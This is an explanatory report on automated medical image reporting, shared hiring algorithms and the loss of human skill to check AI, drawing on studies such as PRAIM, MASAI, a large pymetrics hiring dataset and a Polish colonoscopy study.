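The software scores each image for how likely it is to show something abnormal. The vendor or the hospital sets a threshold so low that almost no abnormal image scores below it. Images below the threshold get a final report of "normal", and a radiologist reads the rest. Scoring a normal image above the threshold does little harm, because a radiologist then reads it as she would have without the software. But a patient whose abnormal image scores below the threshold wrongly gets a normal report.

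Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest x-rays, 6,000 of them normal, and the software clears 1,800 of the normal x-rays and misses 0.2% of the abnormal ones.

| | Reported automatically as normal | Sent to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 normal films | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| 4,000 abnormal films | 8 | 3,992 |
| All 10,000 films | 1,808 | 8,192 |

The software's specificity is only 30%, which would be unacceptable in a radiologist but does little harm here. Radiologists have 18% fewer films to read. The software's sensitivity is 99.8%, but the share of its automatic reports that are right is slightly lower, at 99.6%. Eight of the 1,808 are wrong, or one in 226. These errors will go uncorrected unless a doctor later doubts the report and orders another test.

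These invented figures are close to some real ones. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, reports that its product ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% on 9,579 chest x-rays from Finnish primary care.

### What regulators allow

ChestLink was the first autonomous chest x-ray product to get a Class IIb CE certificate, which permits sale in the European Economic Area. Class IIb is the European Union's second-highest risk class for medical devices. Sectra (2026), a Swedish imaging company, announced in March that it was buying Oxipit, ChestLink's maker. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* confirms that Sectra now owns ChestLink.

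One known user of ChestLink is the Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which takes 110,000 chest x-rays a year and installed the software for preventive health checks, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* says the software can report 26% of the clinic's chest films. That would be nearly 29,000 films a year, though the clinic may not let the software report all of them.

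Vara (2026), a Berlin company, announced on 2 September that its mammogram software had received a Class IIb certificate for what the company calls autonomous triage. The software can report clearly normal screening examinations alone, and at least one radiologist reads every other examination. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the certificate covers organised screening only, not women with symptoms, and that Vara has not named the body that assessed the software. Programmes may still use this mode only where national guidelines allow it. Vara says in its post about the certificate that it does not expect programmes to adopt the mode immediately.

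British hospitals cannot use either system in this way. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that current law prohibits this, because medical radiation regulations require a human operator to sign the report.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not appear to have authorised any software to report x-rays or mammograms alone, although in 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal images for diabetic eye disease with no clinician interpreting them. The chest x-ray product described in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) is a detection aid that locates suspected abnormalities. Aidoc's First Read has only an FDA Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts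 Radiology Reports* (2026) describes First Read's output as preliminary text. American caution extends to the order in which films are read, since an FDA summary of one chest x-ray triage tool, reproduced by Innolitics, specifies that the AI's results never lower a film's priority.

### Misses by software and by radiologists

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues compared a commercial tool with the reports radiologists had written on 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. AuntMinnie identifies the tool as ChestLink. Three chest radiologists decided which films were abnormal and which of those were critical.

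| Sensitivity | ChestLink | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| All abnormal films | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Critical films | 99.8% | 93.5% |

ChestLink missed one of 617 critical films, while the radiologists' reports missed 39 of 597. This comparison favors the software, because it cleared only 130 films and sent 1,399 to a radiologist, including 309 of the 429 normal ones. Any reader who flags nine films out of ten will miss few abnormalities. Radiologists may also have seen some minor abnormalities and thought them not worth mentioning.

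The same group made a fairer comparison in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). They ran a commercial tool on 1,961 films, first setting its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 87.2%. The AI then missed as many abnormal films as the radiologists' reports did, but 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists make less severe mistakes because they interpret findings in light of the patient's situation. An AI without that information has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be as safe. In the 1,961-film study, it needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% to make no more critical misses than the radiologists.

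A stricter threshold clears fewer normal films. The next table converts the study's percentages into numbers of films, counting films with only trivial findings as normal.

| Sensitivity | Normal films cleared, of 730 | Abnormal films missed, of 1,231 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 |

Relaxing the threshold from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more normal films but adds 11 misses, or 15 films for each added miss. Relaxing it again to 98.0% clears about three more normal films for each added miss. One of the patients missed at 98.0% was a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist who reported her film had referred her for a CT scan. At 99.0% the AI would have sent her film to a radiologist.

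AI saves a modest amount of work at thresholds like these. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, a Dutch study of several hospitals, estimated that AI could take over 15% of chest x-ray reporting and compared this with earlier estimates of between 8% and 17%.

Results also depend heavily on who the patients are. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which sensitivity ranged from 66.7% to 99.9%. Three of them show why sensitivity alone is a poor guide to how much to trust a "normal" report.

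| Patients | Share of films abnormal | AI's sensitivity | Cleared films that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 99.1% | 10 of 130 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 749 of 936,252 |
| Indian healthcare sites | 0.3% | 66.7% | 1,011 of 1,010,825 |

In Denmark, one in 13 automatic "normal" reports was wrong despite the software's high sensitivity, because most of the patients had abnormal films. In India, only one in a thousand was wrong, but the software missed a third of the abnormal films. A weak system can look excellent if a hospital publishes only the share of "normal" reports that were wrong or only the share of abnormal films that were missed.

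Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, which seems too strong. The 99.9% comes from an earlier study by the same first author, which reported no false alarms among 260,058 flagged films. No reader of x-rays achieves that, so the researchers probably treated every flagged film as abnormal. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective.

### One reader instead of two

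There is much better evidence for a smaller step, removing one of two readers. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI (HealthDay, 2026). In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

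ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that reading workload fell by 44% and the number of cancers found at screening rose by 29%. A programme would get the same 44% cut if 88 of every 100 examinations had one reading instead of two.

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. The readers missed many of these. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

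ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 women, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance. But the researchers had set out to test whether reading with AI was no worse than double reading, and it passed that test with little more than half the work. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity with AI was significantly higher than the 73.8% of standard double reading, according to epocrates.

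MASAI is good evidence that AI can replace the second reader on most mammograms, but weak evidence about removing both readers, since at least one radiologist still read every examination. The trial also introduced AI marks on the images while cutting second readings, and the marks may have helped single readers find cancers that a second reader would otherwise have caught. Those single readers had full authority over their own readings, but the software determined which examinations would not get a second one.

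### The case for leaving the AI alone

The accuracy formula gives a condition for when a reviewer is worth having. Without review, accuracy is simply the AI's own, a. With a correction rate c and an introduced-error rate e, review therefore helps only if

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)c > a.

Subtracting a from both sides and moving the negative term across gives

(1 − a)c > ae, or equally c/e > a/(1 − a).

In the first form, the left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects an AI error, and the right side is the share in which she makes a correct reading wrong. If the AI is 95% accurate, a/(1 − a) is 0.95/0.05, so the correction rate must be more than 19 times the introduced-error rate. A reviewer who corrects 38% of the AI's errors must therefore introduce errors into fewer than 2% of its correct readings. At 99% accuracy, the correction rate must be more than 99 times the introduced-error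 rate.

The condition is even stricter for the films that the software clears. In the example with 10,000 films, the AI clears 1,808 and is right about 1,800 of them, so the factor is 225. A radiologist who caught all eight errors would still lower the accuracy of these reports if she called more than eight of the 1,800 normal films abnormal.

A large German study, PRAIM, came close to testing this condition on real patients. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Vara's software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they judged an examination normal that the software had rated highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one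 of the two readers used the software, and 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were about the same.

Radiologists in the study's AI group still read the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women for further tests, and 20 of those recalled had cancer. If each recall without cancer counts as an error, the radiologists corrected 20 of the AI's errors and introduced 1,885, about 94 times as many.

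The researchers then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and recalls were 15.0% lower.

Reading these examinations also takes time that radiologists could spend on other work. Each reading took a mean of 39 seconds, so reading all 154,891 examinations twice would take about 3,400 hours, or about 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers found. Over the same period, safety-net alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had judged the examination normal. A programme that missed the 20 cancers but still found the 204 would therefore detect many more cancers than one without AI.

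Removing the reviewer can give radiologists more practical control over the cases where their judgement changes the outcome, because they have more time for those images and no longer do checks that almost never find an error. The experiment with 227 radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues supports a similar division of work, in which the AI decides alone when it is confident.

### What the error count leaves out

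The break-even condition treats every error as equally bad, but in medicine a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does k times as much harm, review helps when k(1 − a)c exceeds ae. Suppose a radiologist checks the 1,808 cleared films, finds six of the eight errors and wrongly questions 36 normal films. Her review makes the reports less accurate overall, but it is still worthwhile if a miss does more harm than six false alarms, and a missed lung tumour surely does more harm than six unnecessary scans.

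For the German mammograms, k would have to exceed 94, even without counting the radiologists' time. Doctors took biopsies from only 82 of the 1,905 women recalled without cancer, so most needed only further imaging. Some people would accept 94 such recalls to find one cancer early. But among the examinations not tagged as normal, radiologists recalled only about five women without cancer for each one with it. A programme that wanted to find more cancers could probably do so with fewer such recalls for each cancer found by recalling more women from this group.

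The 20 cancers may also understate what an independent reader would find. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had also classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the group with AI. The difference is only just larger than chance would readily produce, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. Still, automation bias would have this effect, because a "normal" tag encourages a quick look. The median reading time for tagged examinations was 16 seconds. If the tag makes radiologists correct the software less often, a study of tagged readings underestimates how useful a reviewer could be.

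PRAIM has other limits as evidence for autonomous use. Follow-up could be as short as 200 days, so the count leaves out most cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The Next Web objects that the study tested double reading with AI support, a different mode from the one Vara has now certified. The result without readers is a calculation that assumes radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as they did before. The paper's second author, Stefan Bunk, is Vara's chief technology officer.

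The AI's accuracy can also change after a hospital installs it. Vara itself warns that this can happen with new scanners, new sites and a changing population, such as when a programme begins to invite other age groups. In the example with 10,000 films, suppose a new x-ray machine lowers the software's sensitivity from 99.8% to 99.0%. The number of missed patients would rise from 8 to 40, while the share of films that the software clears would rise only from 18.1% to 18.4%. Radiologists would not notice the extra errors because they never see the films that the software clears.

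Software given only the image also has no information about why it was taken. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest film is normal. An automatic report could be correct about the film and still falsely reassure the doctor who requested it. There is also no agreed definition of "normal", and what is unremarkable in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might be worrying in a young one. Oxipit reports that in its work with Leiden University Medical Centre, fully automatic reports "proved premature" because the clinical context was too hard to build in. The hospital moved on to sorting films into normal and abnormal.

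Missing context matters less in breast screening, where the women have no known symptoms and the question is the same for all of them. Screening therefore seems a better place to begin than a hospital ward, where the same clear film can mean different things for two patients.

### The control that remains

When no radiologist reads an image, people can still control the system as a whole. They can choose the threshold, check samples of the cleared images, and stop the software.

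The threshold determines in advance how many missed patients a hospital will accept for each hour it saves. In the Danish data, the choice was between about one miss and about 25. This choice is as much about goals as engineering, and a hospital that accepts the vendor's default gives up part of it. In PRAIM, the thresholds came from earlier German screening data and aimed to tag about 60% of examinations as normal. Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, now sets the operating point for each site. Patients have had little say so far. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

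Departments normally find errors with little extra work by comparing one reader's reports with another's, but they can't do this for images that nobody has read. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random sample of the films the AI has cleared. The sample would have to be large because the errors are so rare. Radiologists should also read these films without knowing the AI's result, because the tag could influence them, as it may have done in Germany.

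ATMON tracks equipment, system health and daily performance, and returns a site to full radiologist reading if these measures go outside set limits. Vara presents it as the continuous human oversight that European law will require. ATMON should catch a fault that changes many scores at once. It also tracks a site's cancer detection rate, but a slow rise in missed cancers would be much harder to detect from that rate. In PRAIM, only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the group with AI came from examinations tagged as normal. If the software began to miss twice as many, the site's detection rate would fall by about 1%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Interval cancers would eventually reveal the problem, but they can take two years to appear.

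Stopping the software also requires enough radiologists to take over. If a programme's radiologists leave 56.7% of examinations unread and then have to return to reading all of them, they will have 2.3 times as many to read. A programme that has let its staff shrink still has the authority to switch the system off, but cannot do so without long delays. A programme must also be able to find and reread the images that the software cleared before anyone noticed the fault.

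## Many employers relying on one screening system

A hospital can find mistakes in its automatic reports by having radiologists reread a sample of the films. An employer could similarly check its screening tool by reading some of the applications the tool rejected. But an employer cannot tell from its own records whether other employers' tools rejected the same people.

Suppose four employers each reject half their applicants at screening, and everyone applies to all four. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all four reject a given applicant is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If all four use the same software and it always gives the same answer for the same applicant, the chance is 50%.

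| Employers that pass the applicant | Independent decisions | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 50% |
| One | 25% | 0% |
| Two | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three | 25% | 0% |
| All four | 6.25% | 50% |

The average applicant passes two screenings in either case, but the shared software rejects the same half of the applicants at every employer. Each employer sees half its applicants fail and can still fill its vacancies from the rest, so nothing looks wrong to the employer.

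If the shared software wrongly rejects an applicant, no recruiter at any of the four employers reads her application. With independent tools, at least one recruiter would probably read it and could judge it for herself. People can therefore lose control over hiring decisions across a whole market, even if every recruiter reviews her shortlist perfectly.

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers. *Systemic rejection* occurs when every employer a person applies to rejects them. Employers' tools can also be only partly alike. Suppose four employers each use a different tool, and each tool independently has an 80% chance of rejecting anyone in one half of the applicants and a 20% chance of rejecting anyone in the other half. Each employer still rejects 50% of applicants overall, but all four reject about 21% of them. This figure is the same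 whether the tools correctly reject weaker applicants or wrongly reject the same people.

### 3.4 million applicants and one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when real employers share a vendor. The vendor, pymetrics, gave them records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could not veto the findings.

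Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model then labels each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". On average, it does not recommend 41.8% of applications.

Applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reuses their results if they apply to another employer in that time. That employer's model may weight the games differently, but it uses the same results. Pymetrics also used 42 models for positions at more than one company.

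Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. If every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants, independently of the others, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers also calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate. The rate of systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position a person applied to, was significantly above that baseline for every number of applications.

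Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, the share would have been well under 1%. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. The 10% figure for people who applied to four positions is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one pymetrics position.

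People who get a job usually stop applying, so those who make four applications may include unusually many people whom earlier employers rejected. This could raise the observed rate even if the models were independent. A simulation avoids this problem. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run its models on them, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person got recommendations from at least 52 models, so nobody was rejected by all of them.

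Nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually screened that person, about 145 on average. Among these models, people had to apply to 25 positions before the chance of failing everywhere fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, so a person would need more applications than this to be confident of an interview.

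### How the test applications compare

The researchers also looked for systemic rejection in an earlier experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. To follow one "applicant" across companies, Bommasani and colleagues grouped résumés that shared a name and other characteristics, such as race, gender and club memberships.

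| Number of applications | No callback from any | Expected if companies decided independently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.4% |

The results did not differ significantly from independence for any number of applications. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be particular to markets where one vendor assesses everyone.

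This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so no invented applicant was a poor candidate everywhere. Real applicants vary more, and some would often be rejected even if every employer judged them separately and well. To isolate the effect of sharing a vendor, researchers would need to compare how different vendors, or human recruiters, assessed the same real people.

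The pymetrics data also contain no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some people whom every model rejected may have been unsuitable for every position they chose. The data don't show whom employers hired, or whether people who failed every pymetrics screening found work through employers that used something else. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is reasonable when a position attracts 2,404 applications on average. They note that when there were fewer applicants, recruiters have shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking.

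It is unknown how far the result extends to other vendors. Tools that read résumés may behave differently from tools that score games. If a shared tool gave inconsistent scores, as Talenteria did in Privacy International's tests, its decisions would vary more from one employer to the next. This would give a misjudged applicant another chance, though only by luck.

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Other vendors' systems are at least as widely used. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used HireVue's algorithms. Applicants see only a series of rejections, like the one that led to *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit against a hiring software vendor.

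### The four-fifths rule and pooled results

A shared vendor can also disadvantage the same groups at many employers. American regulators test for this with the *four-fifths rule*. They divide one group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*, a markedly lower selection rate for one group, but the difference must also be statistically significant.

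Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 white applicants for a finance job and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 45/60, or 0.75, and the difference is statistically significant, so the job fails the test. If only 40 people from each group had applied and each group's rate had stayed the same, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Now suppose the same vendor also screens applicants for a warehouse job.

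| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 0.96 |

The pooled figures pass easily, but that doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance. Researchers from pymetrics had published similar pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled the data. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 0.90.

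They then tested each position separately, because American guidelines define adverse impact job by job. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against them. The share was 5.3% for Asian applicants and less than 2% for women.

The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. (Stanford HAI describes these figures as shares of people, but they are shares of applications. 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position.) The 26% figure does not mean that the models turned down that share of Black applications because of race. If the models had recommended every group at the rate of the group they recommended most often, 11,513 more of the roughly 40,000 Black applications to these positions would have been recommended, along with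 29,320 more Asian applications.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the data roughly fit the warehouse and finance pattern. Dilution also seems to explain much of the pooled result. The shortfall of 11,513 is about 29 for every 100 Black applications to the affected positions, but only about seven for every 100 Black applications overall, so averaging in the many positions that pass the test is enough to hide the ones that fail.

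Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 did, so they think they have underestimated the total. They also can't say what causes the disparities. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also notes that the models learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. Adverse impact can lead to a legal investigation but does not by itself show that an employer broke the law.

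An employer that relied on the pooled audit would have missed a disparity in its own vacancy, even though the vendor had the data to find it. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools also appears to tell auditors to merge data from different employers. An employer can ask the vendor for results on each of its positions, but it would need data from other employers to find systemic rejection.

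### Different models that make similar mistakes

Employers might avoid the problem of a shared tool by buying from different vendors, but this would help less if the vendors' models tend to agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

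The team also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for various jobs, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the 20th power). If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none. When each employer used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. Using a variety of models therefore prevented most systemic rejection but left far more than independent decisions would. Some of that 20% may have been a poor fit for the job.

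In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated where the agreement comes from. They tested two versions of ten models from different providers: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the finished model after *post-training*, which teaches it to follow instructions. The models chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other one. If each model's usual choice were decided by a coin toss, a given candidate would be excluded about 1% of the time.

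Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about skills and experience, which employers presumably want. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. An employer that switched vendors to avoid an age bias might well find the same bias in the new tool.

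The models were fairly small, and their inputs were lists of traits instead of full résumés. The results still suggest that auditors cannot predict exclusion across a market by testing one model at a time.

### Why varied algorithms exclude people too

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that most objections to monoculture fail. Its main point is that the number of jobs limits how many people employers can hire. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90.

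Suppose two employers each have one job, and candidates A, B and C apply to both. If the employers share an algorithm that ranks the candidates A, B, C, one employer hires A. The other also prefers A but hires B because A is taken, so rejection by one employer does not mean rejection by both. The coin-toss example gives a different impression because it counts people who pass a screening, and several employers can pass the same person.

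Employers that use different algorithms can still leave out someone they all like. Suppose two employers each hire one person. If one ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, they hire A and C. B is not hired, despite ranking second on both lists. If both rankings reverse the next year, the employers hire C and A, and B is again without a job. So using different algorithms does not guarantee that a different person goes without a job each year.

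A single algorithm also has some advantages for applicants. Someone whom every employer wants can choose the job she likes best. In simulated markets run by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all employers used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. A shared model therefore gives less of an advantage to people with the time and money to apply widely.

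This answers the claim that monoculture must put more people out of work well. It is less convincing about human control, because Hedden and Raghavan study a market in which algorithms make the whole decision. They reason that if monoculture is fairly harmless in that extreme case, it is probably harmless in milder ones. But a fully automated market has no recruiters who could correct a mistake. Where recruiters do review applications, none of them will ever read the ones a shared screen rejects.

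They reply that being considered by a person is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that it may bring confidence or interview practice. That is often true for a given applicant. But recruiters who read different people's applications may also hire different people. This doesn't add jobs, but it makes it more likely that somebody will correct a particular error.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider the worry that a shared algorithm leaves people unable to improve their prospects. They call this a caricature, since a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics system comes close to that caricature, because the vendor reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, and a new qualification does not change them.

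### The information that a shared algorithm loses

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that one shared algorithm usually gives employers less information than several independent judgements, whose errors partly cancel out. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, employers with separate, equally accurate algorithms hired better people than employers that shared one. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan had earlier shown that each employer can have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared algorithm, even when the employers together would hire better people if none did.

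A shared algorithm may also learn too little about candidates. If it always favours those who look best on current evidence, it gathers no evidence about good candidates it has underrated. Separate algorithms underrate different people, so employers using them try out a wider range of candidates overall. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, and separate algorithms again did better than a shared one.

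They propose combining the separate algorithms into a single system that uses all their information. In the simulations of hiring quality, averaging the separate scores gave the best results. They doubt that this is practical, because someone would have to collect all the data and build all the models first. The benefit would also be smaller if the models make the same mistakes, as the language models did.

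Competition might also help, since an employer could profit by hiring good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. But the employer first has to discover that such people exist. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screening stage and see how they do. Each employer that did so would pay to interview people its tool had rejected, while others using the same tool could wait to learn from the results.

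## Loss of the skill needed to check the AI

People who reread films that software has cleared, or interview applicants whom a tool has rejected, must still be able to judge a film or an applicant without the AI's help. They keep that ability by practising, and AI takes over some of the work that gives them practice.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches it. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the process normally. But skills fade without use, and an operator who only watches gets little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated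 systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

Bainbridge also noted that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that nobody could expect later operators to have the same skills. Much of the research on AI in radiology similarly relies on readers who trained before today's AI tools existed. This is true of most of the Nottingham readers, for example, so their results cannot show how well someone who trained alongside AI would catch its errors.

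A radiologist who works with AI still looks at images all day, so she loses less practice than an operator who watches a control panel. But when the AI misreads an image, she gets no warning like the alarm that often alerts the operator to take over.

### How the loss can feed itself

Suppose a reviewer gets used to seeing each film with the AI's marks on it. She searches fewer films for herself, so she gets worse at finding what the AI has missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 films, the reviewer corrected 20 of the AI's 50 errors and introduced 19. If she corrects only 15 for lack of practice and still introduces 19, 946 readings are correct after review, fewer than the AI's own 950. The department would then get more readings right without her, and if it drops the review, she gets even less practice.

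Reviewers can lose this skill without anyone being careless. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while together they erode the skill. Comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer also doesn't show a manager this decline, because it reflects only the reviewer's present ability and not her ability before the AI arrived.

If the AI keeps improving, the department may be right to delegate more each time. But the AI could later fail, or be given an unfamiliar kind of case, after the people who would once have noticed the problem have lost the skill to do so.

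*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) distinguishes three ways AI can leave people less able to check it. Experts can lose a skill they had (deskilling), trainees may never acquire it ("never-skilling"), and people who learn from flawed AI outputs can mistake errors for correct answers ("mis-skilling"). Experts can practise a skill they have lost, but trainees who never acquired it would have to learn it for the first time.

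### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The most discussed evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, not x-rays. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines this rate among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres.

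In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on randomly chosen days and stayed off on the others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done in the three months after, on days when the software was off. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to allow for doctors getting used to the software.

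| | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off | After AI arrived, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

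A reader who saw only the last two columns would conclude that AI raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because AI had already weakened the unaided performance of the doctors in their comparison groups. A hospital that judges AI by such a comparison would make the same mistake as the manager who looks only at the reviewer's present ability.

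But only the choice of which days had AI was random, so other differences between the two periods could have affected the comparison. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubted that people with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

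Detection with AI, at 25.3%, was also below the original 28.4%, though that difference was not statistically significant. Deskilling alone does not easily explain this. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection both with and without AI. But the same pattern would appear if doctors had lost skill and the software only partly made up for it. Figures from similar centres that had no AI in those months might have shown which explanation was right.

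Chance may have contributed too. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as often happens after an unusually good period. About two-thirds of the overall fall also came from the five women doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

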